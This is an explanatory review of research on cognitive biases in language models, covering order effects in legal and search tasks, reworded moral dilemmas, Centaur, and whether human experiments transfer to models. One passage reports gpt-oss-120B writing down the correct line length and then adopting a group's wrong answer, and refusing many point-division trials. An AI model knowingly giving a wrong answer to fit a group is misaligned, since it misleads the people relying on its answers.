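*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each case had a part suggesting guilt and a part suggesting innocence, and the models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. In some trials they also rated it halfway through. Judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people had already rated the same cases.

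The order of the evidence shouldn't matter, but people gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last. The table shows how much higher, in points on the scale:

| | One rating | With an earlier rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o had roughly the same bias as humans. Its effect in the first column is larger, but the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 had a weaker bias in the same direction. These differences are approximate because each condition contained a slightly different mix of cases, but the effect in GPT-5.2 remained significant after Bessis and colleagues adjusted for this.

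Giving an earlier rating raised GPT-4o's final rating of guilt in both orders, by 0.70 points when the incriminating part came first and 1.27 points when it came last. In people, an earlier rating lowered the final one when the incriminating part came first and raised it when that part came last. GPT-5.2 was closer to the human pattern, with almost no change in the first case and a rise of 0.33 points in the second.

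Asking models to take more care did not reliably reduce the order effect. An instruction to reason thoroughly reduced it by 0.32 points in GPT-4o but did not reliably change it in GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased the effect by 0.39. The models had to reply with only a number, so these instructions didn't test whether written-out reasoning would change the effect.

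### When the model has to find the evidence

Newer models may ignore the order of evidence when they are given all of it, but be strongly influenced by that order when they must search for the evidence. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions about invented people and events. The first page of search results contained a document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and a neutral one. The models could search or open a document only three times in total.

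When the prompt supplied the full evidence, putting the misleading document first had no detectable effect in nine of the ten models. When the models had to search, it made the wrong answer more common in nearly all of them. In a separate test, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The figures are in percentage points:

| Model | Rise in wrong answers, misleading document first | Loss of accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
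|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 42.0 |

Greater capability didn't consistently help. GPT-5.6 Sol is a stronger model than Luna but depended more on the order of the documents. The models also made errors for different reasons. With the misleading document first, Claude Opus 5 opened the correct document in only 58 of 200 trials, but it never gave the wrong answer in those 58. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the correct document in 193 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them.

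Xiao and Yu tested no human participants, so their results don't show whether these effects are larger in models than in people. Trusting the first result is also reasonable with ordinary search engines, which try to put the most relevant page first.

### Recent models are still easy to tell from people

In *Just Be Human*, Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) gave 11 bias tasks to 914 people and 12 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They trained a standard classifier to tell the two groups apart by their answers, then tested it on a model left out of training. Given one random person's answers and one random set from a model, it would correctly identify which was which about 99% of the time. The figure was at least 98% for every model and for a system designed to impersonate survey participants.

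Some of this difference may arise because models answer correctly. One task asks how many committees of two can be formed from ten people, and a capable model can calculate the answer, 45, while people often guess. Dgani and colleagues used only one version of each task, so their data can't show whether a model's bias is absent, exaggerated or reversed.

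## Can psychology experiments designed for people be used on models?

Researchers can learn something from giving human experiments to models, but the evidence they need depends on which of three things they want to do:

- Predict what people will do. This takes new human results to check the predictions against, including the size of each effect. How the model arrives at its answers doesn't matter.
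- Describe how a model behaves. This takes answers that hold up across wordings, formats and situations like those of ordinary use. Human results matter only for comparisons with people.
- Infer what goes on inside a model. This takes results that one explanation predicts and its rivals don't.

All three raise the question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A test can be valid for people but not for models. For example, when Meyer, Garcia and Wulff gave personality questionnaires to 56 models, most of the differences between models came from response bias.

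### Predicting what people will do

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), an early large test, gave GPT-4 the written scenarios from 154 psychology and management experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 75.4% of the main effects, but often at the wrong size. With a few extreme values removed, its effects averaged 1.43 times the originals. Only 19.44% of its 95% confidence intervals (97 of 499) contained the original effect size. GPT-4's effect was too large in 51.5% of cases and too small in 29.1%.

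GPT-4's 95% confidence intervals contained the original estimate in 19.44% of cases, but comparing that share with 95% overstates the mismatch. The original estimates contain sampling error too, so even a perfect repetition with the same number of people would capture them only about 83% of the time. GPT-4's intervals were also narrower than the originals in 97% of cases, which lowers the expected share further. But they would have to be about one-eighth as wide as the originals for chance alone to bring the share down to 19%, so most of the mismatch is probably real.

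Cui and colleagues measured effects as correlations (r), which uniform answers can inflate just as they inflate d. The average r was 0.240 in the original studies and 0.321 in GPT-4. In an experiment with two equal groups, the same shift in scale points would produce both averages if the spread of GPT-4's answers were 27% smaller than that of people's. GPT-4's higher average may therefore reflect more uniform answers rather than a stronger reaction.

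GPT-4 also produced significant results for 71.6% of the effects that were not significant in people. Some of these effects may be real but too small for the original studies to detect. Still, a researcher who used GPT-4 to screen ideas would get positive results for most of them. A later version of the paper added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 and found similar results. All three models were less successful on socially sensitive topics such as race.

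GPT-4's training text may have included reports of some of these experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* by having GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even for studies that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended, so memorisation can't explain that success. However, GPT-4 again overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley of the QUT School of Economics and Finance. GPT-4 underestimated many effects in the earlier study, which suggests that the factor isn't constant and that researchers can't correct the predictions just by halving them.

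A test from April 2026 included a newer model. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Of these, 244 had also seen an AI system's verdict on each headline, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". For each rating, the prompt described the participant's politics and sometimes their age, gender or education, and the model supplied the rating:

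| | Preference for own side's headlines, in points | Variation in ratings explained by the verdicts | Correlation with people's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.3% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.2% | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 | 0.1% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00 | 16.8% | 0.72 |

The last column compares how much the verdicts changed ratings in 63 combinations of headline, political group and verdict. GPT-5.2 came close to people on every measure. Gemma's correlation was almost as high, but its changes were too small, so a high correlation is little evidence that a model's changes are the right size. Llama greatly exaggerated the effect of the verdicts, which accounted for 16.8% of the variation in its ratings, against 0.3% for people. Because this share grows roughly with the square of the shift, Llama's shift was about eight times as large relative to the spread of the ratings.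 Hoq and Weninger set the temperature to zero, which probably inflates that figure somewhat.

One good match doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would do as well in another experiment. A safer approach is to measure the model's error on a few people and correct for it. Suppose a model predicts that a message will raise support for a policy by an average of 10 points among 10,000 people. Researchers then run the experiment on 500 of them and find a rise of 5 points, but the model had predicted 9 for that group. Subtracting this 4-point error from the overall prediction gives a corrected estimate of 6 points. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when such corrections make estimates more precise. This partly answers the criticism that researchers who have to check a model against people might as well study only people.

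### Centaur and the reworded dilemmas

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model trained on more than 10 million human choices. Its developers say it can simulate human behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language". According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur predicts participants' decisions in its test data well and performs remarkably well on a set of tasks that its developers call a cognitive decathlon. Centaur also lacked the Llama chat model's strong preference for inaction in the 2025 moral dilemmas. Training on human choices therefore seems to help with experiments similar to those in the training data.

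Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether this extends to unfamiliar questions. They took 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. A total of 374 people rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). These are four of the scenarios, with the average ratings before and after the change:

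| Change | People | GPT-4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → +1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| "Taking a shortcut" → "running" on a marathon course to win | −2.51 → +1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" → "shave" him | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |

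All four models that Schröder and colleagues tested matched people almost perfectly on the original scenarios and much less well on the reworded ones:

| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
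| People | – | – | 2.20 |

People's ratings of the original scenarios correlated at 0.54 with their ratings of the reworded ones. Reusing the old human ratings would therefore have predicted the new ones about as well as GPT-4 mini did. Centaur did only slightly better than that, and no better than the Llama model it was built from. With 30 scenarios, neither difference is reliable.

These results contradict the claim about "any experiment". They don't show that Centaur fails at most experiments, because Schröder and colleagues chose changes they expected models to miss. Some of the new scenarios are bizarre, such as closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", and people disagreed widely about how to rate them. Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalise to similar strings of words and can't be expected to generalise to similar meanings. This overstates their own data, since Llama's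 and Centaur's ratings changed more than half as much as people's did. None of the four models was a reasoning model, and newer models may respond to a word like "rightfully" more often.

### Describing a model: what happens when the prompt names the experiment

A model can also produce a famous effect because the prompt names the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this in 41,904 trials. Some prompts named the experiment, while others presented the same task as routine work. Each task had a classic version and a version with invented content, and some prompts included a sentence describing the model's personality.

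One of the tasks comes from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people say which of several lines matches another in length. Before they answer, actors posing as participants all give the same wrong answer, and about a third of people go along with it. In Bose's version, the wrong answers appeared in a shared transcript. The other tasks in the table are anchoring, framing and sunk cost, which is the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. The model is gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, without a personality sentence:

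| Effect | People | Classic, unnamed | Classic, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% |
| Anchoring (0 = none, 1 = full) | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing, in points | +50 | +2 | +62 | +2 | +79 |
| Sunk cost, in points | +35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same model conformed much more than people do in one column and not at all in another. When it conformed, it sometimes wrote down the correct answer and then said it would follow the group, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. Two smaller Llama models hardly ever conformed, named or not, unless a sentence described them as warm and cooperative.

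The columns for prompts that don't name the experiment are better evidence of ordinary behaviour, because users rarely say they are running an Asch experiment. Asch's participants didn't know what he was studying either. Naming the experiment may simply tell the model to behave like a typical participant. Bose proposes testing this by naming the wrong experiment, but hasn't done so yet.

Findings of no effect also need careful interpretation. When the prompt included no name, gpt-oss-120B chose the safe option almost every time under both framings, which left little room for an effect. The sunk-cost prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective, which practically supplied the answer.

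A single sentence about the model's personality could erase or reverse a bias. When Bose described the model as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others", conformity disappeared, and the framing effect in the named versions went from +62 to −32 points on the classic problem and from +79 to −46 on the invented one. The model may have recognised the expected result from the name and disagreed with it, in keeping with the description. The result rests on one model and one scenario of each kind, so it may not generalise.

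Bose describes three ways in which a human experiment can fail to transfer to a model.

A sentence that assigns the model a personality can determine an experiment's outcome by itself. In an experiment on returning favours, the "cooperative" model agreed to a costly request 100% of the time and the "skeptical" one almost never did, whether or not anybody had done it a favour, so the experiment measured how closely the model followed the personality sentence.

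Repeated answers from one model can also be a poor substitute for a population. People tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences (the false consensus effect). In Bose's version, the "others" were repeated runs of the same model, and the model underestimated agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 points. This apparent reversal of the bias comes from the choice of comparison group. Suppose a model chooses tea in 95 of 100 runs and estimates that 70% of others would too. That estimate is 25 points too low for copies of itself but could be right for people.

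Finally, models can refuse to answer more often in some conditions than in others. When gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between two groups of people in the named classic version, it refused in 23.8% of trials without a personality sentence and about 2% of trials with one. Any comparison of favouritism between these conditions would therefore leave out a much larger share of answers from the first. Bose's software at first recorded the refusals as formatting errors because it didn't recognise their curly apostrophes.

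### How much contamination matters

Invented content guards against a model having seen the exact test, but the model may still have read what such tests usually show. When the prompt included the "cooperative" sentence and named the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46% of the classic trials but in 4% of those with invented symbols. This would be expected if its conformity depended on the familiar version, though Bose notes that the symbols were also harder for the Llama models. The framing effect in gpt-oss-120B was larger on invented content, so recall of the textbook percentages can't explain it. The model could still have learned that framing experiments generally make people switch options.

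General knowledge of psychology helps a model predict people, provided that the studies used to check its predictions are new. When the aim is to describe the model itself, prior exposure to a test matters if the model responds differently to that test than to the questions users ask. Such exposure most undermines claims about the model's internal processes, because a model trained on descriptions of conformity experiments can reproduce the human rate of conformity without responding to social pressure.

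### Why the same bias can have different causes

The philosopher David Thorstad recounts in *Cognitive bias in large language models* that Tversky and Kahneman originally studied biases as evidence of the mental shortcuts behind them. Each shortcut should produce a characteristic error, so they took the error as evidence for the shortcut. This reasoning can fail even in people. Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by supposing that people start from the anchor and adjust their estimate step by step, but according to Thorstad, two decades of studies that traced people's reasoning found no sign of this process in the early experiments.

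Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found that people and models can reach similar results in different ways. They had 110 people and two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between options A and B 100 times. Nobody told them the odds, but after every round they saw the outcomes of both options. In one task, A always gave 0 points, while B gave 1 point in 90% of rounds and lost 10 points in the rest. B loses 0.1 points per round on average, yet people chose it 71% of the time, as if they gave the rare loss too little weight. When another task reversed the signs, so B usually lost 1 point and occasionally won 10, people mostly avoided B.

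The models made the same mistakes overall. The table compares them with two simple rules. One picks whichever option paid more in the last round. The other recalls three past rounds at random and picks the option with the better average in those three. The figures for the rules are calculations for this comparison:

| | Chose B, rare loss | Chose B, rare gain | Followed the last round, rare loss |
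|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 28% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, history restated | 74% | 16% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, ordinary chat | 85% | 14% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini, history restated | 90% | 33% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary chat | 82% | 49% | 91% |
| Rule: last round only | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Rule: three random rounds | 73% | 27% | 68% |

Both rules neglect the rare event, because most rounds and most small samples don't contain it. With three random rounds, the chance of missing a 10% event is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. In the second column, Gemini with its history restated is almost identical to people (74% against 71%), but the last column shows that it followed the most recent round more closely than people did.

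The models differed more from people in the order of their choices. After B lost 10 points, the models avoided it in the next round and then mostly returned to it. People were most likely to choose B three rounds after the loss, and then gradually became warier of it, as if they thought another loss was due. A surprise also made people more likely to switch, whether from A to B or from B to A. Among those who had just chosen A, 58% switched to B after seeing B lose 10 points, compared with 48% after seeing it win 1. None of the models did this. Horowitz and Plonsky explain the human pattern as a search for regularities in the sequence. The rule of three random rounds can't reproduce that pattern either.

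Reliance on the last round doesn't fully explain the models' choices. In the rare-gain task, GPT-4o mini in ordinary chat instead mostly followed a simple rule, staying with an option that had just paid off and otherwise switching. Because both options usually pay nothing in that task, this rule makes the model alternate between them, which explains the 49%. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones might calculate the averages.

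Even these rules only summarise choices, so they rule out some explanations without identifying what the network computes. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, similarly fitted a small interpretable model to the causal judgments of more than 20 language models and a matched group of people. To learn more about what the network computes, researchers have to change the network itself, as Raimondi and colleagues did when they swapped activations between base and fine-tuned models.

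Centaur's ability to predict people's choices likewise doesn't show that it can explain what causes them. Its developers regard it as a candidate for a unified theory of the human mind, partly because its internal representations grew more similar to human behaviour during training. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) replies that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, since it proposes no mechanisms and could be fitted to data from any source, human or not. The internal similarity is worth studying, but good predictions alone don't answer this objection.

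A reversed bias is equally weak evidence that a model lacks the human mechanism. If something in a model pushes its answers 20 points in the human direction, and caution learned in fine-tuning pushes them 35 points the other way, the result is a 15-point reversal, even though the human-like tendency is still there. Bose's framing results come close to demonstrating this. Adding the "skeptical" sentence changed the effect from +62 points to −32, and removing it brought the human-like effect back. The sentence changed only the prompt, so whatever produced the original effect was still in the network.

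### When is a bias a mistake?

A model's answer can depart from an experiment's norm and still be sensible if the experimenter chose the wrong norm. In a 2024 blog post, Thorstad describes his view as cautious optimism. He argues that many claims of bias in models are weaker than they look, but that some are correct. He counts something as a bias in a model if it would be one in a person, which avoids the question of whether models are subject to norms of their own.

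One of Thorstad's examples is a version of GPT-3 that Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained to classify texts about pairs of drugs. The five possible labels included "negative", meaning no interaction, which was correct for 85.2% of the training texts. Lin and Ng replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and argued that an unbiased model should choose each label 20% of the time. After training on the full set, the model chose "negative" 72% of the time, which they called availability bias. Thorstad replies that a model with no other information should rely on how common each label is, so if anything it chose "negative" too rarely. His reply is convincing for the full training set, but after only 100 examples the model had chosen "negative" 97.7% of the time, more than the label's true share would justify.

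The same argument applies to Bose's anchoring result. An anchoring bias requires giving a number more weight than it deserves, but gpt-oss-120B was asked about an invented quantity and had no information except the anchor, so using it may have been reasonable. However, Thorstad accepts that some models show framing effects like those in the disease problem, and that these are undesirable.

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should try to remove biases. They argue that mental shortcuts often serve people well, and that a model without biases isn't neutral, because somebody has to decide what the corrected answer should be. For example, developers make a moral choice whether they program a self-driving car to swerve and hit one pedestrian instead of three or to stay on course.

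A model with a larger framing effect can still make better decisions, because the bias score measures only how consistent its choices are. For example, a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $4 has an average gain of $1. If the toss is described in two equivalent ways, a model that always refuses it shows no framing effect and earns nothing. A model that accepts 90% of the time under one description and 70% under the other has a framing effect of 20 points, but earns an average of 80 cents per toss offered if both descriptions are used equally often.

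Dentella and colleagues extend their doubts to biases towards the word "yes" or "no", but their argument is less persuasive here because they don't explain how such a bias could be useful. Their article is also a commentary with no experiments, so it doesn't show how often removing a bias makes real decisions worse.

### What a transferred experiment needs

The small models that asked less for a mug than they would pay for one are a useful test case. Before describing them as undervaluing what they own, researchers should meet these conditions:

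1. Check that the model understands the task. If it names $5 as its lowest selling price, it should refuse an offer of $4 and accept one of $6.
2. Check that the manipulation works as it does in people. Participants in the classic experiments held a real mug, whereas a prompt only states that the model has received one. Researchers could ask for the minimum and maximum price of a mug that the model neither owns nor wants to buy. If the answers are again about $5 and $8, ownership has nothing to do with the gap.
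3. Use unfamiliar content and leave the experiment unnamed. Mugs are the standard object in this research. An invented object would be better, with enough detail about similar goods that the model has something to base a price on.
4. Give people the same prompts. Their selling prices may also fall when the mug is imaginary, which would make the models look less unusual.
5. Vary the objects, wordings and models, and report refusals.

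Meeting these conditions would let researchers describe the prices the models state. To find the cause, they would also need a case where the explanations predict different results. The gap should be wider when the other party is a poor student than when it is a supermarket chain if the models are being considerate, but it should stay the same if they are only responding to the words "minimum" and "maximum".
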